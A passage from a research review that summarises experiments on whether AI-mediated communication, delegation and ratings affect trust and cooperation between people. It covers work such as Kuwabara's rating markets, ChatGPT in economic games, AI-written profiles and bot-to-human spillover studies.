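| Contracts | Lower (−2.16, p = 0.006) | Possibly lower (−1.76, p = 0.078) |
| Same partner | No clear difference (−0.22, p = 0.59) | No clear difference (0.06, p = 0.82) |
| Ratings | Higher (0.43, p < 0.001) | Higher (0.57, p = 0.03) |

The estimates are regression coefficients for hours of service, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the earlier market made no difference. Kuwabara also puts the ratings group's lead in trust at roughly 1.6 hours, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.43, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The gain in trustworthiness disappears if one compares the ratings group with the first three rounds of the unprotected market instead of the last three. Kuwabara cautiously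 suggests that ratings keep trustworthiness from falling as far as it does after contracts or repeated dealings.

Repeated dealings with one partner neither reduced nor built trust in strangers. Yamagishi's theory would suggest a more negative result.

Kuwabara repeated the comparison of contracts and ratings five years later, with 120 participants at another university, to test whether the contract group had withdrawn only because losing a strong guarantee came as a shock. This time the contract had only a 50% chance of catching poor work, which lowered trust and trustworthiness to the same level as under ratings. After both protections ended, the ratings group was still more trusting and more trustworthy. A day or two later, participants rated statements such as "most people are basically honest" on a seven-point scale. The ratings group averaged 5.01 and the contract group 4.10. These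 answers are valuable evidence because they concern people in general, not only moves in a game. But the second study had no unprotected group, so the gap could mean that contracts lowered trust, that ratings raised it, or both.

Kuwabara's explanation is that trust grows under moderate risk. People are reluctant to deal with strangers without protection, but a strong contract removes the risk they could learn from. Ratings leave some risk, so a client who hires a well-rated stranger still has to decide to trust them. Kuwabara suspects that clients learn mainly about themselves. After trusting several strangers with good results, they come to see themselves as trusting people, and positive feedback strengthens that view as praise would.

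The third study tried to bring out this self-image in real eBay users. Kuwabara recruited 475 people online and excluded 62 whose information was missing or wrong. Participants played a trust game with $5 at stake and reported their eBay feedback either before or after it. Among those who reported it first, people with more positive feedback sent more money and returned more. Among those who played first, feedback didn't predict how much they sent or returned. Buyer feedback was associated with trust, and seller feedback with trustworthiness.

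This fits the explanation, although Kuwabara never measured self-image directly. For trust, the coefficient on positive feedback was 0.71 when people reported their feedback before playing and 0.10 when they reported it after. That difference is only suggestive given the standard errors, but the difference for trustworthiness is clearer. The study is also evidence against a lasting spillover, because being an active eBay user made no difference by itself and a good record mattered only when people had just been thinking about it. Records from real platforms are better evidence of the effects of years of use.

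Kuwabara's simulated partners never cheated, which makes any rating system look better than it is. An earlier experiment by Bohnet and Huck used real partners and ratings that covered only the previous round. Cooperation under those ratings rarely exceeded 50%, and trust fell back to the level seen without ratings once they were removed. Kuwabara concludes that a rating system may have to produce a lot of cooperation before it can build trust.

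### Trust while the protection lasts

In *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, Robbins (2016) challenges the view that contracts harm trust. In two survey experiments, 1,388 American online workers read about imaginary car mechanics and 1,419 read about imaginary students on a group project. Each participant rated ten descriptions, which varied at random in whether there was a contract, whether regulators could impose a fine, and other details. On a scale from 0 to 10, a binding contract raised trust in the mechanic by 0.61 and in the student by 0.37. The threat of a fine raised it by 0.75 and 0.56, while a verbal promise had almost no effect.

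Robbins also asked whether each answer reflected the situation or the person's character. For the mechanic, the threat of a fine added 1.41 points among respondents who credited the situation entirely, but only 0.28 among those who credited character entirely. Respondents who credited character trusted more overall. But Robbins did not assign these views at random, so trust may have shaped them rather than the reverse.

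These results conflict less with Kuwabara's than they seem to. Robbins measured trust in one person described to participants while the contract was in force, and contracts also raised trust at that stage in Kuwabara's market. Based on a laboratory experiment, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) also argue that trust and strong enforcement can complement each other. These findings don't show how people treat strangers once they no longer have a contract.

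Ratings might also weaken ties between trading partners, because someone who can check any stranger's record has less need for a regular supplier. Strahringer and Corten, in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?*, tested this with 168 people in a Dutch laboratory. Groups of six traded for 20 to 30 rounds. Partners agreed on an exchange and could then send up to five units more or less than they had promised. In some groups, everyone could see how each player had treated all the others, while in the rest, players knew only how their partners had treated them.

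Ratings did not weaken the ties between players. Players with ratings were more generous and earned about 7% more, but traded with slightly fewer people. Strahringer and Corten suggest that ratings help players find a good partner quickly and stop looking. Players also seemed to give each other less credit for generosity, since the link between a partner's generosity and the gift a player sent at the end was over 40% weaker with ratings. But because players with ratings were more generous overall, players finished about equally close in both conditions. Strahringer and Corten did not test trust in outsiders, but players who settle early meet fewer strangers they could learn from.

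### Which of these does an AI agent resemble?

None of these experiments tested AI agents, so the comparison is an inference from the agents' features. An AI agent can enforce terms, choose partners, or pass on what others have said about them, and one product may do all three.

An assistant that holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive works like Kuwabara's contract. Its user will probably buy freely with its help and, if Kuwabara is right, be warier of strangers without it. But this may depend on whether the user notices the protection. After each round, Kuwabara's software notified clients in the contract group that the agent had satisfied the contract, which reminded them why the work was good. An assistant that handles payment silently would give no such reminder.

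An assistant that recovers the money in about half of all frauds could fall into the harmful range that Bohnet and colleagues identified, where buyers no longer need to check sellers but sellers can still profit from cheating. The limits of that range would depend on what each side stands to gain or lose.

An assistant that screens partners is harder to match to one of the experimental conditions. If it keeps sending its user back to one dependable plumber, the closest comparison is Kuwabara's group with a regular agent. That group trusted strangers no more than people without protection did. If the assistant introduces a new plumber each time, tells the user what is known about them and leaves some risk, it is more like a rating system. But if it screens so strictly that nothing ever goes wrong, it no longer resembles one, because the user has no more risk to take than under a contract.

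Passing on reputation looks the most promising, but much depends on whether the person or the agent decides how much to risk. The clients in Kuwabara's experiment read the ratings and made that choice themselves. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal closed sales without asking their owners. If an agent acted on ratings in the same way, its owner would have no act of trust to look back on. If ratings build trust by changing how people see themselves, most of the benefit should disappear when the agent decides. If they instead build trust by teaching people about others, a message that a stranger kept their word might be enough.

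Kuwabara's market could be adapted to test whether handing decisions to an AI assistant reduces trust in strangers. All clients would see the same ratings, but half would choose their own hours while an assistant chose for the rest. Everyone would then move to the unprotected market. If the clients who had chosen for themselves trusted strangers more, the loss of trust would come from handing over the decision, and a designer could avoid it by having the assistant only advise the user.

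## Experiments in which AI writes, decides or moderates for people

When someone hands a decision to an AI assistant, the person on the other side of the deal may react to the AI as well as to the offer. Experiments that have tested these reactions directly are the best evidence on the first of the three links, that AI mediation changes how people deal with one another.

### When ChatGPT plays for someone else

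Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people online in the UK for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In every game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. That player still received whatever the decision earned, so treating ChatGPT harshly cost a person money.

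In some groups, ChatGPT was randomly assigned to make the player's decisions, while in others the player chose whether to use it. When the use of AI was disclosed, the partner gave two answers, one for the person and one for ChatGPT. When it was hidden, the partner gave a single answer without knowing whether the person or ChatGPT would decide.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a simplified trust game, in which the sender either sends 2 units or keeps them. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate earn 8 units each. A player who plays safe earns 4 or 5, depending on the partner's choice, while one who cooperates alone earns 1. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 units, and neither gets anything if the other refuses.

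| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT | Earnings lost in that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends the money | 74% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Trust game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 3.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% | 3.2% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% | 7.4% |
| Coordination: picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 8.7% |
| Ultimatum game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 10.1% |
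| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | 10.4% |

The losses in the last column come from an earlier version of the paper, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*. They are what two people would lose if each believed that ChatGPT was deciding for the other, so they reflect how people react to ChatGPT and exclude the effect of its own choices.

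The drop from 74% to 62% in the share who trust is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but clear in a sample this large. The amount returned to a sender who gave up 2 units fell from 2.55 to 2.35, which reduced the sender's profit by over a third, from 0.55 to 0.35.

Some of this wariness was mistaken. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so the 30% of players who played safe against it earned 5 units instead of the 8 they could have had. Wariness was more justified in the trust game, where ChatGPT often sent money but returned little when it was the recipient. In the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, ChatGPT was generous enough that average earnings rose when AI was involved, despite how people reacted to it.

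Dvorak and colleagues also let some players personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred truth or harmony. Participants thought this brought ChatGPT's decisions somewhat closer to the player's own wishes, but they treated the personalized version no better than the unpersonalized one.

When players didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as if they faced a person. On an index that combines all seven decisions, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. They did so even though most expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Players delegated 41% of decisions when they could do it secretly and 38% when they had to do it openly. In both cases, they delegated the decision about whether to trust more than half the time.

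From the decisions alone, the 647 raters could tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made a decision better than chance in only one of the five games, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read a written reason for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games, partly because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical. The experiment used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so raters might well find the task harder today.

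### The disclosure dilemma

These results complicate the drafting of a disclosure law. Suppose 38% of recipients in the trust game let ChatGPT decide, which was the average rate of open delegation. If senders don't know which recipients delegate, about 74% of senders trust them. If senders do know, only 62% trust those who delegate, and the overall rate falls to 0.62 × 74% + 0.38 × 62%, or about 69%. Disclosure therefore reduces cooperation somewhat, and much of the loss falls on those who disclose. A recipient who gets the money keeps about 3.5 units on average, so one whose chance of getting it drops by 12 points loses about 0.4 units a game, which a player can avoid by not disclosing.

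This result doesn't mean that governments should leave AI use hidden. Senders who knew that ChatGPT was the recipient were right to be careful, and secrecy would have kept that information from them. Players in the hidden groups also never found out whether their partner had used AI, because they got no feedback between games, whereas Laura Mack, the tenant facing eviction, did find out. The experiment shows that people cooperate with a partner who might be using AI, but not how they would treat their next partner after discovering that the last one had used it.

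Dvorak and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content. They recommend adding measures that give people a reason to trust the systems, such as independent and rigorous testing. Such measures should help where people's distrust is mistaken, as it was in the stag hunt. They would help less in the trust game, where accurate testing would have shown senders that ChatGPT keeps most of the money.

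A similar dilemma arises with chatbots that don't communicate on anyone's behalf. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found that AI partners created more closeness than human ones, but only when participants believed the AI was human.

It is hard to judge from the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues how much disclosing AI use lowers trust. Everyone who knew about the AI answered twice, once for a person and once for ChatGPT, which invites a comparison. No group met only partners who openly used AI. Trust may therefore have dropped in response to AI itself or to seeing AI next to a human alternative. An older series of experiments on rental listings separates these two explanations.

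### Suspicion and the written word

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles and rated how much they would trust each host on a 100-point scale. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves. The "AI system" existed only in a ten-second video that showed it turning a Facebook page into a profile.

In the first experiment, one group believed that hosts had written all ten profiles and another that AI had written all ten. Both groups gave an average trust rating of 66.6. In the second, participants were told that hosts had written some profiles and AI had written others, but not which. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. For the profiles that earlier raters had found most trustworthy, each step up a six-point scale of suspicion was associated with a 2.5-point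 drop in trust.

Something in the text might have caused both suspicion and distrust, so the third experiment randomly varied what participants believed about the profiles. It used 15 profiles that earlier readers had found AI-like and 15 they had found human. When participants thought all the profiles were ordinary, the AI-like ones scored 1.8 points higher than the others. When labels marked the AI-like profiles as generated, they scored about 2.5 points lower. Jakesch and colleagues call this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

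The effect appeared only in mixed sets. If it works the same way in games, disclosure may do the most harm while some people use AI and others don't, and less once nearly everyone does. But this is a guess from one kind of text in 2019, before most readers had used a chatbot. Later tests of labels have not always found a penalty. One 2024 experiment labelled both AI-generated misinformation and human writing as AI-generated, and found no significant effect on credibility.

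These experiments changed what readers believed about the AI but kept the text the same. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, instead varied whether people had AI help while writing. They had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. Each person had an independent chance of seeing "smart replies", short ready-made answers from a Google system that predates today's chatbots. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies.

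The researchers chose at random whose partners had smart replies, so they could estimate how the replies affected the conversation. People whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. They also wrote more positive messages, even when their own smart replies were excluded. This was probably because the suggestions were cheerful. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers gave some pairs negative suggestions, and their conversations were more negative in tone than those of pairs given positive suggestions.

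Participants who thought that their partner had used many smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative and more domineering, and felt less close to them. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. The link between suspicion and worse ratings held after Hohenstein and colleagues controlled for actual use, which suggests that some people were judged harshly for smart replies they had not used. The researchers did not manipulate suspicion, though, so the cause may run the other way. Someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine wrote the messages.

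Smart replies are a few words long, but today people more often write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, released in November. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, rewrite each of six real posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. Then 214 LinkedIn users each rated four posts without knowing that AI had altered any of them.

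AI rewriting made no detectable difference to how trustworthy the posts seemed. The estimated effect was 0.016 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125, so an average effect larger than an eighth of a point is unlikely. When the researchers then asked participants which posts AI had altered, 49% of the answers were right. Most errors were altered posts mistaken for human ones. Participants recognized 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones. Asking the models not to sound like AI didn't make their posts harder to detect, and participants identified those posts slightly more often than posts the models had simply refined.

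One of the four instructions was for the model to add an idea the author hadn't had. Readers found these posts 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the model had only refined, although nobody had checked the added ideas. The danger here is that people trust too much, and a survey of generalized trust would not show this as a problem.

Readers who have no reason to think about AI therefore seem to judge altered posts much like any others. Those who later said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did rate the altered ones lower, but the correlation was weak and the researchers had not assigned anyone to be suspicious. How far these results apply outside the study depends on how often real readers wonder whether AI was involved, which the study could not measure because it did not mention AI until the end.

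### Paying to punish AI users

People may think worse of a host for using a writing tool because they see it as a sign of laziness. One participant in the rental experiments called AI profiles handy but a bit lazy, "which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about." *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, similarly attributes the negative response less to AI itself than to the belief that someone has outsourced a personal effort.

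Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend money to punish others for using a language model. They first paid workers to count small pictures in a crowded grid, at 20 pence for each of five correct answers. Some workers could press a button to see the answer from Gemini, Google's model. Next, 491 people from a representative British sample each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and brought the spender no financial gain.

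All the workers they judged had earned the full £1, so the only difference was how they had done it.

| Tasks on which the worker used AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use observed | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Destroying 36% of a bonus cost the participant about 7 pence. Participants also varied widely around the average, and half destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus even when the worker had used AI for every task. People destroyed almost a tenth of the bonuses of workers who had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was spite.

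Niszczota and Grützner draw attention to the first row, where workers who reported no use of AI lost slightly more than workers whom the experimenters had observed not using it, presumably because some participants didn't believe them. The difference is statistically significant but under two percentage points, and the self-reporters did not lose significantly more than workers who never had access to AI. The researchers describe a "lose-lose dynamic" in which people punish AI users and distrust those who say they did without. The punishment of heavy users is well supported, but the evidence for distrust of honest non-users is much weaker.

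This experiment measures resentment of an unfair gain better than it measures distrust. A participant who burns a worker's bonus may still be willing to lend that worker a ladder. Participants also judged 13 cases in a row, nearly all about AI use, so they almost certainly compared users with non-users. In the picture-counting task, pressing a button replaced all the effort, and people may feel differently about a tenant who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a letter.

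A yes-or-no disclosure label doesn't reflect the graded penalties. It puts the worker who used AI once and lost 14% in the same category as the one who used it for everything and lost 36%, which gives light users a reason to hide their AI use. Joos and colleagues likewise argue that disclosing a grammar correction is not the same as disclosing that AI wrote the whole text. A label that gave the degree of help would be fairer to light users, but somebody would have to verify it, and disclosures are easiest to verify when a platform makes them about its own software.

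Evidence conflicts on whether the penalty will fade as people get used to AI. In the money-burning experiment, people who often used language models punished heavy use less severely, but in the games, earlier experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. Better models could weaken the penalty, because they leave fewer traces in a text and so should raise less suspicion. They could also strengthen it, because their users need to make less effort. Gemini could not reliably count the pictures, so Niszczota and Grützner had to pick grids that it had counted correctly. Newer models have also replaced that version of Gemini.

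### Helping groups find common ground

In the experiments described above, AI worked for one side, and researchers studied what the other side thought of it. The results are more encouraging when AI works for everyone in a conversation.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate between people who disagree, and called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group in the UK each wrote an opinion on an issue such as Brexit, immigration or the minimum wage. The model drafted a statement meant to express what they had in common, the members criticized it, and the model revised it in response.

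In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Views within the mediated groups also moved closer together. This did not happen in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to have caused the shift.

This is good evidence that AI can help people agree, which is valuable in a democracy, but agreement is less directly related to trust. Someone can sign a joint statement about immigration and still expect the other signatories to cheat. If the mediator does most of the work of finding agreement, members also have less chance to learn what the others are like, and Putnam's theory would then give little reason to expect trust to grow. On the other hand, members who see their opponents endorse a reasonable statement learn something good about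 them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

AI can also help in a conversation by suggesting what each member might write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* tests whether this affects whom people choose to talk to. The experiment put 711 Americans into 80 online sessions, where they discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and after each round people could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

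In a third of the main sessions, participants wrote without help. In another third, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, suggested messages based on the participant's own opinion. It was instructed to reinforce that opinion "even if it is divisive". In the remaining third, its suggestions also drew on the other members' opinions and were meant to acknowledge their points. The researchers then measured how far participants ended up in groups with people who agreed with them, on a scale from 0 (no sorting by opinion) to 1 (complete sorting).

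When the suggestions took the others' views into account, sorting fell by 0.135 over the session. When they took only the user's views into account, sorting didn't change significantly compared with unaided conversation, although the average opinions of different groups moved further apart. Only 6% of participants changed their position, so the fall in sorting came mainly from people staying with, or moving to, groups that disagreed with them. The same underlying model therefore had different effects depending on whose views were taken into account, which matters for commercial assistants because they mostly serve one user at a time.

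Participants could have been considerate without any AI, so the researchers ran further sessions to test whether advice would be enough. The screen constantly displayed a reminder to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. People wrote slightly more positive messages, but sorting did not fall. This comparison is less reliable than the others because participants were not randomly assigned between these sessions, held in May 2026, and the main experiment, held months earlier.

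People made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they sent, and the AI wrote about 37% of all messages in the more considerate condition. But the messages that participants wrote themselves also became more positive. Everyone in a session saw suggestions, so they could guess that others were using them too. In this respect the sessions resemble the rental experiment in which all the profiles supposedly came from AI, and readers trusted the hosts as much as usual.

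The session lasted about half an hour, and the researchers report no later follow-up. They note that attempts to reduce polarization one person at a time often have short-lived effects. The preference for diverse groups might therefore be gone by the next day, or might last only while people have an assistant at hand. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that few researchers have measured how well language models perform in deliberation, despite much speculation.

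### From one partner to people in general

All of these experiments measure how people treat or rate specific people, such as a game partner, the host of a flat or the members of a chat group, so most of the trust they measure is particularized in Cohen's sense. A guest who trusts one host less because of an AI label may book with another.

Distrust of AI users could still become distrust of strangers if people cannot tell who uses AI and begin to suspect everyone. The experiments offer some evidence on this, and it is mostly reassuring. In the third rental experiment, being in a mixed set did not lower the ratings of human-like profiles. Compared with the control group, participants rated these profiles about two points higher when they saw labels, and also when they had neither labels nor a prompt to think about authorship, though neither difference was significant. Players in the games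 gave unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. Only the money-burning experiment found suspicion of people who said they had not used AI, and the effect was small.

But each of these tests lasted minutes. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, interviewed 32 social media users about AI copies that would post and chat on their behalf, and concluded that such copies could make people more sceptical of an online community as a whole. That scepticism would take months of ordinary use to appear, so tests this short would miss it. The games also had no comparison group that played without any mention of AI, so it is unclear whether the presence of ChatGPT alone had already lowered people's trust in human partners.

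Jakesch and colleagues also measured trust in people in general, using a questionnaire adapted from Yamagishi's scale of generalized trust, which participants completed after rating the hosts. The researchers used the answers to predict the ratings and found that more trusting people gave hosts higher scores. They did not report whether people who had just read supposedly AI-written profiles trusted others less than the control group did, but anyone could check this in their published data. A difference would be surprising, because the task took about six minutes and reading ten profiles is unlikely to change how much most adults trust people in general.

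## Experiments on whether dealing with AI changes how people treat one another

Since 2024, several research teams have tested more directly whether dealing with AI changes how people treat each other. In most of their experiments, participants first deal with an AI or with a partner they believe is human, and then with someone new.

### Ten rounds with a robot, then ten with a stranger

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a robot or another participant. In both cases the partner was really a simple program, so only the label differed. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the participant's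 previous move. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a real person.

People cooperated less in the first ten rounds if they thought they were playing a robot, much as players did with ChatGPT in the games described earlier. The new finding is that, in Study 1, participants who thought they had played a robot also cooperated less with a human in the next ten rounds (odds ratio 0.48).

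The odds of cooperating are the number of times someone cooperates for each time they defect. If people who had met a supposed human cooperated 60% of the time, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.48 would lower those odds to 0.72, which means cooperating about 42% of the time. The ratio of 0.74 in Study 2 would lower the same 60% to about 53%. Because the researchers' model gives each participant a separate baseline, the gap in raw percentages would usually be somewhat smaller.

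| First partner | Study 1: odds of cooperating with the next person | Study 2: odds of cooperating with the next person |
|---|---|---|
| "Robot" instead of "person" | × 0.48 | × 0.74 |
| Tit for tat instead of random | × 3.11 | × 1.93 |
| Always cooperated instead of random | × 1.86 | × 1.60 |
| Always defected instead of random | Similar at first, then falling | Similar at first, then falling |

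Study 2 gives better evidence than Study 1. In Study 1, each participant's new partner had been through the same condition, so two people who had both met a robot could start warily and confirm each other's caution. People who had met a robot were also more likely to doubt that the new partner was real, and some may have thought they were still playing a machine. Harrell and Traeger had also assigned whole sessions of about 50 people to a condition, which leaves more room for chance differences. In Study 2, they assigned people individually and paired them regardless of condition. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the robot's effect was smaller but still clear (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.89).

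### Copying a partner and losing empathy

Harrell and Traeger distinguish two kinds of spillover. People may copy the behaviour they have just met, so someone whose partner cooperated goes on to cooperate with others. Or they may feel less empathy towards a machine and carry that lower empathy into their next interaction with a person. A cooperative AI should improve how people treat strangers if they only copy its behaviour, but even a well-behaved AI will do some damage if dealing with it lowers their empathy.

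The results fit both. A tit-for-tat partner raised later cooperation by about as much whether participants thought it was a robot or a person, and the robot label lowered cooperation whatever the strategy. Because the two effects were roughly independent, we can multiply their odds ratios. In Study 2, these were 1.93 for tit for tat rather than random choices and 0.74 for the robot label, so the odds of cooperating with the next stranger were about 1.4 times as high after a tit-for-tat robot as after a person choosing at random. They were higher still after a tit-for-tat person. In the same study, the benefit of a tit-for-tat first partner had disappeared by the fifth round, and the benefit of one who always cooperated had disappeared by the third.

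Just before the first game, participants in Study 2 answered questions about empathy, such as how compassionate they felt towards their partner. Those expecting a robot scored 0.91 points lower. People who reported more empathy for the first partner later cooperated more with the second, and adjusting for empathy raised the odds ratio for having met a robot from 0.74 to 0.82. In the illustration above, this shrinks the gap from about 7 percentage points to 5, so empathy might explain a third of the effect. This estimate is uncertain because the study did not assign empathy at random, and some people may be warmer towards both robots and strangers.

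The rest of the effect needs another explanation. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may find a robot more predictable, so switching to a human partner feels risky. This would be closer to distrust than a loss of empathy is, because people would be cooperating less out of doubt about the stranger. But the prisoner's dilemma cannot show whether people cooperate less because of such doubt or because of indifference.

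The empathy explanation also requires that people treat machines worse than they treat humans. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people's prosocial behaviour differed notably between artificial agents and humans, but such differences do not appear in every setting. In a group game reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants gave similar ratings for trust and fairness whether a teammate was labelled as AI or as human. In settings like that one, there may be little coldness towards machines to carry over to people.

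### Harm from a bot or the loss of a person

Everyone in Harrell and Traeger's experiments met either a supposed robot or a supposed person first, and no group started directly with the second partner. In the illustration, people cooperated with the second partner 60% of the time after meeting a "person" and 53% of the time after meeting a "robot". If a group with no first partner had also cooperated 60% of the time, that would mean meeting the robot reduced cooperation. A rate of 53% would mean the robot had no effect and meeting a supposed person increased cooperation.

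The experiments give much more support to worries about AI replacing human contact than to worries about AI itself. The distinction matters a great deal for someone who uses a chatbot but still sees as many people as before. It hardly matters for a newcomer who asks a chatbot about the neighbourhood instead of asking a neighbour, because they miss the human contact either way.

A companion experiment is somewhat reassuring about settings where people and machines mix. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, placed 2,192 participants in networks of four, each with two people and two bots. Members took turns giving up to ten tokens to the next member, after seeing how much that member had given to someone else. Participants in half the networks were told about the bots, and the rest believed everyone was human. People who knew about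 the bots gave 0.54 fewer tokens on average.

But a further breakdown indicates that they were mainly stingier towards the bots. When both the recipient and the member who would give to them were human, people who knew about the bots gave 0.07 tokens more than people who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.67. The interval doesn't rule out a modest drop in giving, but the estimate gives no sign that the stinginess spread to humans. Participants could see at each step whether the recipient was a bot, which may have helped them treat humans and bots differently.

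### Harsher judges and more indifferent bystanders

People also seem to judge others' work more severely after working with AI. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to think up a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always GPT-4, but it was presented either as an AI or as another participant called "Alex". Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by a stranger called Taylor.

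Participants who had worked with the AI rated Taylor 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower than the other group did, so a randomly chosen person from the AI group would give the lower rating about 57% of the time. The difference persisted when participants believed that Taylor would never see the rating, which suggests that those who had worked with the AI hadn't merely become less polite. They were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot. A separate group of 946 people found the captions from the two conditions equally funny, so the AI had not set a higher standard.

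During the task, participants had been more demanding with the AI and had treated it more as a tool. Tey and colleagues think that this manner carried over to Taylor. This is plausible, but the same gap would appear if chatting to "Alex" had put people in a generous mood. All the participants also rated the same caption, so we do not know whether they would have been as hard on a good one. And people who judged Taylor's jokes harshly might still trust Taylor in other matters.

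In four experiments with 2,425 people, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) found that people who received an unfair share of a resource from an AI were later less willing to punish a human for unfairness than people who had received the same share from a person. The effect appeared even when the second situation was unrelated to the first. The researchers call this *AI-induced indifference* and suggest that people blame an AI less for being unfair, and so feel less urge to act against injustice afterwards.

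This might matter to democratic oversight even if generalized trust stayed the same. A tenant used to arbitrary refusals from software may be slower to object when a letting agent treats a neighbour badly. But a person can tolerate unfairness without thinking worse of people in general. Harrell and Traeger also point out that these participants never dealt with a fair AI, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of interacting with AI at all.

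The evidence from smaller studies is less consistent. Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, had 158 people solve a difficult language task with help from either a human or a chatbot. They measured prosociality with tests of implicit attitudes and dictator games, in which one player decides alone how to divide money with another. Working with the chatbot reduced prosociality only among women. They link this to the women's falling trust in the chatbot's good intentions. An effect in half of such a small sample could easily be due to chance. Harrell and Traeger, with far more participants, found that gender made no difference to the effect of having met a bot.

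### Machines that seem to have feelings

If a lack of empathy for machines causes the harm, making machines easier to empathize with might help. Harrell and Traeger suggest that robots that look more human or have humanlike emotions might bring people's cooperation closer to the level they show towards humans. Another set of experiments suggests the opposite.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, their idea of a human being shifts towards the machine. In one of the five studies, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally perceptive or emotionally limited. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully developed human. Those who read that AI was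 emotionally perceptive put AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, compared with 27 and 83 for those who read that it was emotionally limited.

Next, everyone read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they might win. Among those who had read about perceptive AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In another study, 331 people read about a customer service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human staff. When the assistant seemed emotionally skilled, 37% donated, compared with 50% when it only summarized the customer's details.

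Whether AI led people to dehumanize others depended on the kind of ability it had. A medical program with impressive analytical ability but no emotional skill did not have this effect. When Kim and McGill described an expressive robot as also having X-ray and infrared vision, people instead attributed more humanity to each other. This fits their theory, because people contrast themselves with a machine that is obviously unlike them.

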